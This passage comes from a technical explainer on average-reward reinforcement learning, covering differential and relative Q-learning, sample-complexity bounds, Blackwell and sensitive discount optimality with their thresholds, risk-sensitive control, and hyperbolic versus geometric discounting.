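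The convergence theorem requires a communicating MDP whose values are unique up to a constant, and suitably decreasing step sizes. Every table entry must also be updated infinitely often, with none falling too far behind the others. Under these conditions, $\bar R$ converges to the best gain, and so does the gain of the policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state. The theorem applies only to values stored in a table, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

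### Relative value iteration and the lost contraction

Value iteration without discounting repeatedly replaces the estimated value of each state with the right-hand side of the optimality equation. If the robot never searches on a low battery and all values start at 0, the value of a high battery goes 2, 3.75, 5.31, 6.92, … and grows without limit. It exceeds the value of a low battery by 1, 1.75, 1.56, 1.61, …, a difference that approaches 1.6. Relative value iteration, which D. J. White published in 1963, prevents this growth by subtracting the value of one reference state from every state's value after each round. The amount subtracted approaches the gain.

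A learning version, RVI Q-learning, uses the same first two lines as differential Q-learning, but replaces $\bar R$ with a function of the table, such as the value of a single reference action in a reference state. This leaves one fewer number to store but requires a good reference. If the agent rarely visits the reference state, the estimated gain improves slowly. Wan and colleagues found that RVI Q-learning did well with some reference pairs and badly with others on a queuing problem with 88 state–action pairs. The good reference pairs tended to be those that occur often under an optimal policy, which a designer doesn't know in advance. Differential Q-learning worked well over a wide range of settings.

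Neither method has the guarantee that made discounted value iteration easy to analyse, which was that each round multiplied the distance between two guesses by at most $\gamma$. Without discounting the factor is 1, so the distance need not shrink. Two guesses that differ by 5 in every state still differ by 5 after any number of rounds. Ignoring such constant differences and looking only at how the states compare doesn't always help. An example is a machine that alternates between state $x$, which gives reward 1, and state $y$, which gives reward 0. If value iteration starts from 0, the estimated value of $x$ exceeds that of $y$ by 1, 0, 1, 0, … forever, while the true difference is ½. Moving only halfway to each new guess reaches ½ after one round in this case, but in general the speed of convergence depends on properties of the environment that the learner doesn't know.

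*Feasible Q-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the two Q-learning methods above were proven to converge eventually, but with no bound on how long it takes, because their updates are not contractions. The paper's algorithm instead runs discounted Q-learning while gradually raising the discount factor towards 1. Each update is then a contraction, although the contraction weakens and its fixed point moves as the discount factor rises. The bound depends on the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the starting state has almost no effect, under the policy for which this takes longest. The algorithm doesn't need to know the mixing time, but the guarantee is weak. The number of samples grows with the eighth power of both the mixing time and the desired accuracy, so halving the permitted error requires 256 times as much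 data.

### How much data a learner needs

Newer results replace the mixing time with the span of the optimal bias, which is the difference between its highest and lowest values. The span is the most total reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state, and it also determines how much errors in the learned model matter. Suppose the robot overestimates by 0.01 the chance that a search leaves its battery high. A high battery is worth 1.6 more than a low one, so each search looks 0.016 better than it is. If all states had the same bias, errors in the transition probabilities would not affect how good a search looks.

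Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, study what they call the plug-in approach. A simulator provides $n$ samples of every action in every state, the learner estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and then it solves the estimated MDP as if it were the true one. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the permitted shortfall in gain. The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy. For the robot it is 4, because draining a high battery takes four searches on average. With constants and logarithms left out, the bounds on the total number of samples are:

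| Method | Samples | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a rising discount factor | $SA\,t_{\text{mix}}^8/\varepsilon^8$ | nothing |
| Plug-in, undiscounted | $SA\,D/\varepsilon^2$ | nothing |
| Plug-in, discounted | $SA\,H/\varepsilon^2$ | an upper bound $H$ on the bias span |

Zurek and Chen also prove lower bounds that match both plug-in results up to constant factors, so no method that fixes its number of samples in advance can improve on those results by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems of a given diameter or span. Halving the error now takes four times as much data instead of 256 times as much.

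With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter, because an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in at most $D$ steps on average and loses at most 1 per step. The span can also be much smaller. If the robot's world also contained a shed that takes a million steps to reach and offers nothing special, the diameter would be at least a million, but the span would hardly change. The discounted version of the plug-in approach may therefore need far fewer samples, if the learner knows a good upper bound on the span. Earlier work by the same researchers showed that a learner can do without this knowledge if the number of samples grows by additional logarithmic factors.

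The method that maximizes average reward with the least computation uses a discount factor, purely as a computational aid. The learner sets the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ in proportion to $\sqrt{nH}$, so it looks further ahead as its data improve. A shorter horizon would distort the goal, and a longer one would make the plan too sensitive to errors in the model.

The constants are still too large for practical use. For 100 state–action pairs, a span of 1, a permitted shortfall of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the discounted theorem requires more than 600 million samples of each pair. Zurek and Chen did not try to reduce the constants, and their results are useful mainly for showing how the required number of samples grows.

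The span alone does not determine a task's difficulty when there are further conditions. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), agents must also satisfy a long-run constraint, and the difficulty depends on the span, on the agent's behaviour before it settles down and on how much room the constraint leaves. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026), agents prepare for the worst among several possible environments. The paper proves that the span in the expected environment and the span in the robust problem are independent, so a small value of one does not guarantee a small value of the other.

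### Neural networks

Large problems require neural networks in place of tables. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts a popular discounted algorithm in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their values. "Soft" means the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, which encourages exploration. The new version, ASAC, subtracts an estimate of the gain from each reward and drops the discount factor. To fix the free constant, it subtracts the critic's value at one arbitrary point from all the others.

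Simulated robots that fall over pose a further problem, because the episode ends and an average over endless time no longer applies. Earlier work treated the reset as one more step with a fixed penalty of 100. That penalty can be far too large or too small if rewards have a different scale, so ASAC bases it on the average size of recent rewards.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested ASAC on six simulated movement tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid) with 20 random seeds each. The baselines were ARO-DDPG, ATRPO and APO, which are average-reward versions of three other discounted algorithms. In the learning curves, ASAC learned fastest and reached the best final performance, while the baselines failed to make meaningful progress on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. But none of the baselines has the bonus for randomness, and Adamczyk and colleagues attribute much of the difference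 to it. The comparison therefore supports soft methods within the average-reward approach, but provides little evidence about whether averaging beats discounting.

The Swimmer task is more relevant to that question. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, the discounted soft actor-critic performed poorly over 30 seeds. It could solve the task after the discount factor was carefully tuned, but remained sensitive to the exact value. The average-reward algorithms did well without such tuning. This is only one task, and benchmark comparisons often omit it because it is so difficult for discounted methods.

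Average-reward methods can also be unstable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) ran differential Q-learning with a neural network on the Atari game Breakout and found that the estimated gain could diverge. An update to a table changes one entry by exactly $\alpha\delta$, but an update to a network changes weights that many entries share, so the value may change by a different amount. Even with a linear approximation, the change is $\alpha\delta$ times the squared length of the feature vector for the state and action. The convergence proof for tables requires the estimated gain to change in proportion to the values, and this no longer holds.

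Their remedy is to measure how far the network's values actually moved and to update $\bar R$ by $\eta$ times that amount. This steadied the estimate from all three initial guesses they tried and improved scores early in learning. The evidence comes from a single game, with four runs for the estimates and eight for the scores, so it supports the diagnosis more strongly than any general advantage in performance.

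### Rewards that the average ignores

The main objection to average reward is that no finite stretch of rewards affects it, however long. An agent that loses 1,000 at each of its first billion steps and then earns 2 per step forever has the same average reward as one that earns 2 per step from the start.

An agent that follows the optimality equation falls short of the best possible plan for $T$ steps by at most the span of the bias. The earlier inequality shows that no policy can collect more than $Tg+b(s_0)-\mathbb{E}[b(s_T)]$ in $T$ steps, where $s_T$ is the state that policy ends in, and this agent collects exactly that amount. For the robot, the shortfall is at most 1.6, less than the reward for one search, however long it runs. A policy that wastes a billion steps still has the best gain, but it does not follow the equation, so this bound does not apply to it.

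However, the span can be enormous. Suppose that an agent earns 1.99 per step where it is, and could earn 2 per step after a journey of a billion steps without reward. Maximizing the gain means setting out, although the agent's total reward takes 200 billion steps to catch up with what it would have earned by staying. The bias doesn't help, because the two plans have different gains. If the process never ends, any finite loss is worth a permanent improvement, but few designers who choose the average mean to claim that their machine will run for 200 billion steps. If they expect it to stop much earlier, they should include the chance of stopping in the model, which leads back to discounting.

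### Averages that never settle

The average may also fail to exist. Hutter gives the example of a stream with runs of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. Each run is longer than everything before it, so it always drags the average a long way:

| Rewards received | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average so far | 1 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 |

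The average returns to ⅓ after each run of 0s and rises towards ⅔ with each run of 1s, and it does this forever.

In a finite MDP, an average that fails to converge is only a minor problem. A stationary policy cannot produce such a reward stream, because it cannot count the length of a run. An agent with unlimited memory can, by switching between a lever that gives a reward of 1 and a lever that gives 0. But the inequality above applies to this agent too, so even the highest value its average keeps returning to cannot exceed the best gain. Some stationary policy achieves that gain with an average that converges.

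Outside finite MDPs, the average may fail to converge because the environment itself may impose runs of growing length. Hutter argues that the real world is not well behaved in the required sense, since an agent cannot observe all of it and some events, such as losing an arm, are permanent. He also shows that, for a broad family of discounts, the average equals the limit of the discounted values when both exist.

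A common response is to use the limit inferior, which is ⅓ for the doubling stream, or the limit superior, which is ⅔. The choice affects the ranking, since a constant reward of ½ is better than the doubling stream by the limit inferior and worse by the limit superior.

When rewards are random, the limit inferior can give different values depending on whether the agent takes the expectation before or after the limit. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the agent receives the doubling stream or its mirror image, with every 1 and 0 exchanged. Both streams have a limit inferior of ⅓, so an agent that values each stream first and then takes the expectation values the gamble at ⅓. But the expected reward at every step is ½, so an agent that takes the expectation first gets ½. The two orders always agree when the averages converge and the rewards are bounded. Otherwise they can differ,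 so a designer who adopts the limit inferior also has to decide which order the agent should use.

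## From the average to Blackwell optimality

The average ties B, C and D, and overtaking still ties C and D. Discounting separates all four streams, but the ranking depends on the discount factor. Another approach is to rank policies by the order of their discounted values that holds for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1. This breaks the remaining ties without requiring a choice of discount factor.

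### Expanding the discounted value

Split each reward into the gain $g$ and the difference $r_t-g$. The constant part is worth $g/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$V_\gamma=\frac{g}{1-\gamma}+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(r_t-g)$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights in the second term approach 1, and the term approaches the sum of the differences, which is the bias $b$. Hence

$$V_\gamma=\frac{g}{1-\gamma}+b+e(\gamma),\qquad e(\gamma)\to0$$

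If the can-collecting robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, the high-battery state has a discounted value of exactly $2/\big((1-\gamma)(1+\gamma/4)\big)$, which is about 16.327 at $\gamma=0.9$. Dividing the robot's gain of 1.6 by $1-\gamma$ and adding its bias of 0.32 gives 16 + 0.32 = 16.32.

The same step, applied to running totals, gives the next term. Let $X_t$ be the running total of the differences $r_k-g$ up to and including step $t$. Then

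$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(r_t-g)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tX_t=b+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(X_t-b)$$

The first equality holds because each difference enters every running total from its own step onwards, and the weights from step $t$ onwards add up to $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. The second splits $X_t$ into its final level $b$ and the rest. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the last sum approaches the total gap between the running totals and their final level. Call this $c_1$. Repeating the step again and again gives

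$$V_\gamma=\frac{g}{1-\gamma}+b+c_1(1-\gamma)+c_2(1-\gamma)^2+\dots$$

This is a Laurent series, a power series that may also contain negative powers. If the running totals cycle forever, their long-run average replaces the final level, as in the definition of bias.

For C, the running totals $X_t$ are 1, −1, −1, −1, … and their final level is −1. The gaps are 2, 0, 0, 0, …, so $c_1=2$. For D, the running totals are 0, −1, −1, −1, … and $c_1=1$. The series for the four streams stop there:

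| Stream | Gain | Bias | $c_1$ | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 0 | $1/(1-\gamma)+9$ |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0 | $2/(1-\gamma)-2$ |
| C | 2 | −1 | 2 | $2/(1-\gamma)-1+2(1-\gamma)$ |
| D | 2 | −1 | 1 | $2/(1-\gamma)-1+(1-\gamma)$ |

Much of the literature expands in powers of the interest rate $\rho=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ instead, because the coefficients then follow a simple recursion. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) define each coefficient after the bias as the bias the policy would have if the reward in every state were minus the previous coefficient. Along C the agent passes through states with biases −1, −2, 0, 0, …, so the next coefficient is 3. Along D the biases are −1, −1, 0, 0, …, so the next coefficient is 2. These coefficients differ from the ones in the table, but the first coefficient at which two policies differ always ranks them the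 same way in both expansions.

### Comparing the coefficients in order

When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, each term of the series outweighs all the later ones together. Veinott turned this into a ladder of criteria in 1969. A policy $\pi^*$ is $n$-discount optimal if, for every policy $\pi$ and every starting state $s$,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s)-V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)}{(1-\gamma)^n}\ \ge 0$$

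The numbering starts at $n=-1$, where dividing by $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$ means multiplying by $1-\gamma$, which leaves only the difference in gain. The biases matter at $n=0$ only if the gains are equal, and $c_1$ matters at $n=1$ only if both the gains and the biases are equal. Among the four streams, A drops out at order −1 and B at order 0. C and D tie at order 0 because their discounted values differ by $1-\gamma$, which vanishes. At order 1, dividing this difference by $1-\gamma$ gives 1, so C ranks above D.

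The oscillating pair from the discussion of overtaking, $x$ = 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and $y$ = 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, also gets a verdict. Both streams have a gain of 1 and a bias of −½. Their rewards differ by 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, …, and the discounted sum of these differences is

$$1-2\gamma+2\gamma^2-2\gamma^3+\dots=1-\frac{2\gamma}{1+\gamma}=\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

This is positive for every $\gamma<1$ but tends to 0 as $\gamma \to 1$. The streams therefore tie at order 0, as they do under average overtaking, and $x$ is ahead by ½ at order 1. The preference for $x$ is so weak that an extra 0.001 at any step of $y$ would reverse it, because $y$'s bias would rise by 0.001 and order 0 is compared first.

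If two streams differ in only finitely many rewards, order 0 compares their totals. Order 1 compares the sum of each reward times its date and ranks the stream whose rewards come earlier higher. Order 2 can separate streams that tie on both counts. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, … have the same total and the same average date, but their discounted values differ by $1-2\gamma+\gamma^2=(1-\gamma)^2$, so order 2 ranks the first higher. It is hard to think of a reason for this ranking other than that discounting implies it.

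### Agreement at every order

Blackwell's criterion came first, in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor $\gamma$ between some threshold $\gamma_0<1$ and 1. This is equivalent to being $n$-discount optimal for every $n$. At the starting state, C is the Blackwell-optimal choice because it has the highest discounted value at every $\gamma$ above 0.898.

Only finitely many orders need checking. Dewanto and Gallagher report that Veinott proved that checking orders up to the number of states is enough, and that later work reduced this bound to the number of states minus the number of recurrent classes under the Blackwell-optimal policy. The four-stream MDP has five states and two such classes, so order 3 is guaranteed to suffice, although order 1 is already enough here.

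Unlike the average and overtaking criteria, Blackwell optimality has almost no ties. If two policies have equal discounted values for every $\gamma$ close to 1, their power series are identical, so their expected rewards are equal at every step.

Using the orders above 0 violates finite anonymity. Moving a reward of 1 from step 1 to step 0 leaves the gain and bias unchanged but raises $c_1$ by 1. The agent's impatience vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but it still breaks ties between streams that are otherwise equal. An agent that sees no value in getting the same rewards sooner should therefore stop at order 0, where gain and bias together respect both finite anonymity and Pareto sensitivity. The higher orders are useful to an agent that prefers earlier rewards, other things being equal, but would never give up any of the undiscounted total to get them sooner.

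### Why a threshold exists

In a finite MDP, a last change of ranking always occurs before $\gamma$ reaches 1. The argument has three steps:

1. The discounted values of a stationary policy solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on $\gamma$. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, like the robot's $2/\big((1-\gamma)(1+\gamma/4)\big)$.
2. The difference between two such ratios is again a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points.
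3. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and one of them is optimal at each $\gamma$. All their value curves together cross only finitely often, so after the last crossing the ranking never changes again.

In 1966 Richard Smallwood used this kind of reasoning to divide the discount factors into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. At the starting state, A is optimal for discount factors below 0.898 and C for those above.

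The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. A designer who knows the threshold, or any upper bound on it, can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by running an ordinary discounted algorithm with a discount factor above that value. But such algorithms take longer as $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows.

The threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1 unless something restricts the rewards. The extra 0.001 at the first step of $y$ puts the last crossing between $x$ and $y$ at $\gamma\approx0.998$, and a smaller bonus would move it closer to 1. In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that the rewards are whole numbers between $-W$ and $W$, and that every transition probability is a multiple of $1/M$. Their bounds also cover turn-based two-player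 games.

They first show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state. Each comparison then depends on the sign of a polynomial in the interest rate $\rho$ with whole-number coefficients. For C against A, this polynomial is $1-8\rho-7\rho^2$, and C is better wherever it is positive. If no coefficient is larger than $H$ in absolute value, the other terms cannot cancel the constant 1 while $\rho$ is below $1/(2H)$, a bound that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Here $H=8$, so the ranking of C and A cannot change below $\rho=1/16$. It actually changes at $\rho\approx0.114$ ($\gamma\approx0.898$).

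### Thresholds when transitions are random

For an MDP with $n$ states, Allamigeon and colleagues bound the size of these coefficients and obtain

$$\frac1{\rho_{\text{Bw}}}\le 4\,W\,M^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}$$

where $\rho_{\text{Bw}}$ is the interest rate at the Blackwell threshold. Since $1/(1-\gamma)=1+1/\rho$, this limits how long a horizon the agent can need. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states, and one of their examples shows that this is unavoidable.

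Their example is stated in terms of costs, but it is easier to follow with rewards. An agent can wait, which pays 0, or pay 1 to make an attempt. The attempt succeeds if ten coin tosses in a row, one per step, come up heads, and the agent then receives 1 per step forever. The first tails sends it back to the start. This takes 11 states, with $W=1$ and $M=2$. A single attempt is worth

$$-1+\frac{\gamma^{10}}{1024\,(1-\gamma)}$$

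which is positive only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.99903. An agent that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually, so its gain is 1, while an agent that waits has a gain of 0. But at $\gamma=0.99$ the optimal policy is to wait forever. If success takes thirty heads in a row, $1-\gamma$ has to be less than about one billionth.

In general, the example gives a $1/\rho_{\text{Bw}}$ of at least $(2W-1)M^{n-1}$. The best earlier examples grew only like $2^{n/3}$. The factor $M^{n-1}$ matches the upper bound, but the example does not produce the upper bound's binomial coefficient, and it remains open whether that coefficient is needed. For ten tosses, the upper bound is about 3.8 million and the true value is just over 1,000.

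The problem remains even if we ask only for the best gain. In the coin-toss example, the two policies already differ in gain (order −1), by as much as a reward of 1 per step, but the agent still needs a horizon of over a thousand steps to act on that difference.

### Thresholds when nothing is random

Deterministic MDPs are much easier if the agent only needs the best gain, because every path eventually enters a cycle. A calculation in Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, shows that everything in the discounted value of such a path, apart from the gain term, is at most $4nW$ in absolute value. Two cycles of at most $n$ steps with whole-number rewards have averages that are either equal or at least $1/n^2$ apart. The path with the higher gain therefore has the higher discounted value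 once

$$\frac{1}{n^2(1-\gamma)}>8nW,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac1{1-\gamma}>8Wn^3$$

This is the bound that Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson found in 1996. Allamigeon and colleagues extend it to every order of the ladder. For order $d$, as long as $n$ is large enough, $1/\rho$ at the threshold is at most

$$4W\binom{n+1}{d+4}$$

With 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the limits are:

| Order | Criterion | Upper bound on $1/\rho$ |
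|---|---|---|
| −1 | gain | 666,600 |
| 0 | gain, then bias | 16.3 million |
| 1 | gain, bias, then the next coefficient | 317 million |

For comparison, a coin-toss MDP with 100 states has a $1/\rho$ of about $6\times10^{29}$.

For any fixed order, the bound for deterministic MDPs grows only as a power of $n$. Full Blackwell optimality can require more orders as the MDP grows, but Allamigeon and colleagues show that about $\sqrt{n}$ are enough if $W$ is fixed. The resulting bound on $1/\rho_{\text{Bw}}$ grows like $e^{c\sqrt n\log n}$ for some constant $c$, which is faster than any power of $n$ but slower than the exponential growth in the random case. They also prove that for infinitely many $n$, some deterministic MDP has $1/\rho_{\text{Bw}}$ above $W e^{c'(n\log n)^{1/3}}$, where $c'$ is another constant. Nobody knows where the worst case lies between these two rates.

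The hard deterministic examples rely on rewards that nearly cancel. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for 0 per step or go round a loop that pays 10, −21 and 11. The loop's rewards add up to 0, so both choices have a gain of 0. The loop's discounted value is

$$\frac{10-21\gamma+11\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3}=\frac{10-11\gamma}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2}$$

It is positive below $\gamma=10/11$ and negative above, and it tends to −⅓, the loop's bias, as $\gamma\to1$. In a long loop, small whole-number rewards can cancel much more closely and move the last sign change much nearer to 1.

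Small changes in the rewards can break exact cancellation, which suggests that such thresholds are rare in practice. Asadi and colleagues add independent random noise to every reward in a deterministic two-player game. They prove that the expected value of $1/(1-\gamma)$ at the threshold, capped at the number of strategies, is then at most polynomial in the size of the game and the parameters of the noise. When transitions are random, such noise may not help. The coin-toss example involves no cancellation, so changing each of its rewards by 1% would hardly move its threshold.

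### What a learner can find out

So far the MDP has been known exactly. An agent that has to learn it faces a different difficulty, which Boone and Tuynman illustrate with two states and one unknown number $\theta$. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 2 per step, and staying in the second gives $2+\theta$. Moving from the first state to the second gives 0, and moving back gives 3. The observed rewards are noisy, so the agent can only estimate $\theta$.

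If $\theta>0$, the agent should settle in the second state, and if $\theta<0$, it should settle in the first. At $\theta=0$ both plans have a gain of 2, so the agent should choose between them by bias. It collects 3 when it moves from the second state to the first, which is 1 more than the gain, and loses 2 when it moves in the other direction. It should therefore settle in the first state. The bias-optimal policy is unique for every $\theta$, but it changes abruptly as $\theta$ rises above 0.

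The Blackwell threshold is even less well behaved. At $\theta=0$, settling in the first state is optimal at every discount factor, so the threshold is 0. At $\theta=0.001$, settling in the second state is optimal from both states only if $\gamma$ exceeds 2/2.001, or about 0.9995. The threshold approaches 1 as $\theta$ shrinks towards 0, then drops to 0 at $\theta=0$. An agent that estimates $\theta$ imprecisely therefore cannot estimate the threshold.

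Solving the estimated MDP as if it were the true one does not work either. If $\theta=0$, the estimate will be slightly positive about half the time, however much data the agent has, and the agent will then choose the wrong state. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, avoids this by treating actions as tied at one order if they are within a small tolerance of each other, then comparing them at the next. After $t$ steps the tolerance is $t^{-1/4}$, while the estimation error shrinks roughly like $t^{-1/2}$, so after 10,000 steps the tolerance is 0.1 and the error is around 0.01. The error eventually stays within the tolerance, so the agent recognizes the tie when $\theta=0$, but the tolerance also shrinks to zero, so the agent eventually detects any difference when $\theta\ne0$.

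Boone and Tuynman prove that, in a communicating MDP, the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to 0 at every order, including full Blackwell optimality. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can be very slow. If $\theta$ is 0.005, the tolerance drops below it only after 1.6 billion steps.

The agent may also never know that it has succeeded. Suppose we want it to stop and announce a policy that is correct with probability at least 95%, whatever the true MDP is. At $\theta=0$ it can never do so, because no finite amount of data rules out a tiny positive $\theta$, for which the other policy would be correct.

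The general condition concerns Bellman-optimal policies. A policy is Bellman optimal if no action looks better than the policy's own when judged by the policy's own gain and bias. At $\theta=0$ there are two:

- Settling in the first state gives biases of 0 and 1. From the second state, moving scores 3 + 0 and staying scores 2 + 1, so staying is no better.
- Settling in the second state gives biases of −2 and 0. From the first state, moving scores 0 + 0 and staying scores 2 − 2, so again staying is no better.

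Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner whose errors vanish can also certify its answer in finite time if and only if the MDP has a single Bellman-optimal policy. If it has several, then for each of at least two of them, an arbitrarily small change to the rewards and transitions can make that policy the only one with the best gain. No finite dataset can exclude all these changes. If the MDP has only one Bellman-optimal policy, that policy remains the only one in every sufficiently similar MDP, so the learner can stop once its data exclude all less similar MDPs.

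The condition is the same at every order, so an agent can certify the best gain in exactly the same MDPs where it can certify Blackwell optimality. The impossibility applies only to exact optimality. In the example, the gains of the two policies differ only by $\theta$, so an agent could soon certify that either is within 0.01 of the best. Boone and Tuynman suggest aiming for near-optimality instead, but a tolerance on the gain alone doesn't constrain the bias.

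### Infinitely many states

The existence proof requires finitely many policies. With infinitely many, the value curves of each pair may cross only finitely often while the crossings of different pairs accumulate at $\gamma = 1$. This happens in Hutter's waiting problem, where the best date to switch moves later without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. No policy is optimal for all discount factors close to 1, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

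The discounted values of two fixed streams can also keep crossing as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, the value of the doubling stream, which alternates ever longer runs of 1s and 0s, repeatedly rises above and falls below that of a constant stream of ½. Blackwell's criterion cannot rank these two streams, so it is not complete over all streams, although it can rank any two stationary policies in a finite MDP.

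Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, point to counterexamples even when the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They add that the guarantee can fail unless further assumptions ensure the process mixes well, so its starting state loses its influence.

### Agents that care about risk

Pitera and Stettner are mainly concerned with another failure, which occurs even in finite MDPs. Their agent does not maximize the expected discounted sum but the quantity

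$$\frac1\kappa\ln\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\kappa\sum_t\gamma^tr_t}\Big]$$

where $\kappa$ sets the attitude to risk. Values near 0 give an almost risk-neutral agent. After $t$ steps, all the remaining rewards carry an extra factor of $\gamma^t$, and inside the exponential this has the same effect as replacing $\kappa$ with $\kappa\gamma^t$. The agent therefore becomes less sensitive to risk as time passes, and its best action in a given state can change. Its optimal policy is generally not stationary, so the existence proof can no longer restrict attention to a finite set of policies.

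Their example has three states and is easiest to read as a problem of keeping costs low. From the first state, the agent can do nothing and face a 50% chance of a cost of 8 at the next step, or pay 1 to reduce that chance to 10%. Either way, it then returns to the first state. (The full example adds tiny probabilities of other transitions.) The expected cost of a round is 4 without the payment and 1.8 with it, so a risk-neutral agent pays.

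A strongly risk-averse agent does not pay. At $\kappa=2$, ignoring discounting, doing nothing counts as a cost of about 7.65 and paying counts as about 7.85. To this agent, a 10% chance of the cost of 8 is almost as bad as an even chance, so the reduction isn't worth 1. The agent prefers to pay when $\kappa$ is below about 1.61.

With discounting, an agent that starts at $\kappa=2$ does nothing at first and begins to pay once $2\gamma^t$ drops below 1.61. This takes about 2 steps at $\gamma=0.9$, 22 at 0.99 and 217 at 0.999. The delay grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

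Pitera and Stettner report a weaker result about the stationary policy that always uses the optimal discounted policy's rule for some fixed step, such as step 5. This stationary policy is optimal for the risk-sensitive long-run average when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. In the example, the rule is to do nothing, which is optimal for that average at $\kappa=2$. How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the chosen step. At any fixed $\gamma$, a late enough step gives the nearly risk-neutral rule of always paying, which is wrong for this agent's long-run objective.

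## Discounting that is not geometric

Blackwell's criterion keeps geometric weights and moves $\gamma$ towards 1. Another option is to use weights that are not geometric, such as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … An agent that uses these weights values a reward half as much if it comes one step later instead of now, but only about 1% less if it comes in 101 steps instead of 100. Under geometric weights, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

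When discounting is not geometric, it matters whether the weights depend on delay or on calendar date. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers the pleasure of drinking champagne next 26 September. He might weight it by how far away the day is, in which case the weight changes as September approaches, or by the date, because the 26th is his birthday, in which case the weight stays the same.

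### Delay weights and changes of plan

Suppose a reward that is $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+t)$. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe human choices. The agent can have either 1 at some step or 1.5 at the step after:

| Steps until the 1 is due | Present value of the 1 | Present value of the 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
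| 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Ten steps ahead, the agent plans to wait for the reward of 1.5, but when the reward of 1 is due, it takes that instead, although it has learned nothing new. This is called a preference reversal. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite a human example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

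Reversals can leave an agent with no reward at all. The agent that looked only two steps ahead in Hutter's waiting problem, and so never switched, used the delay weights 1, 1, 0, 0, … Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth also use weights of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because most strategy games do not have such a reward structure.

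Strotz proved that the only delay weights that avoid reversals are geometric. He worked in continuous time, but the idea is easy to follow in yearly steps. Let $d(t)$ be the weight at a delay of $t$ years. In 1956, the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is $d(2)/d(1)$. In 1957, it is $d(1)/d(0)$. If the two ratios differ, the ranking of some pair of rewards reverses between 1956 and 1957. Avoiding reversals therefore requires $d(2)/d(1)=d(1)/d(0)$, and the same argument applied to later years makes every such ratio equal. Calling the common ratio $\gamma$ gives $d(t)=\gamma^t d(0)$.

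### Binding oneself and planning around oneself

Strotz describes two ways to deal with an expected change of mind. The first is precommitment, removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. He had his own university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on earlier payments. Ten steps ahead, the hyperbolic agent would likewise give up as much as 0.034 of immediate reward for a device that stops it from taking the reward of 1. But precommitment closes off options that may turn out to be useful, and Strotz thinks this is why people do not bind themselves more often.

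His other strategy is consistent planning, in which the agent considers only the plans that it will actually carry out and picks the best of them. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with a separate player for each time step. In their example, the agent at step 1 gives the first three rewards the weights 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it gives the second and third rewards the weights 3 and 1. The possible streams are:

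- 4, 0, 0, worth 8 at step 1
- 1, 3, 0, worth 5 at step 1
- 1, 1, 3, worth 9 at step 1

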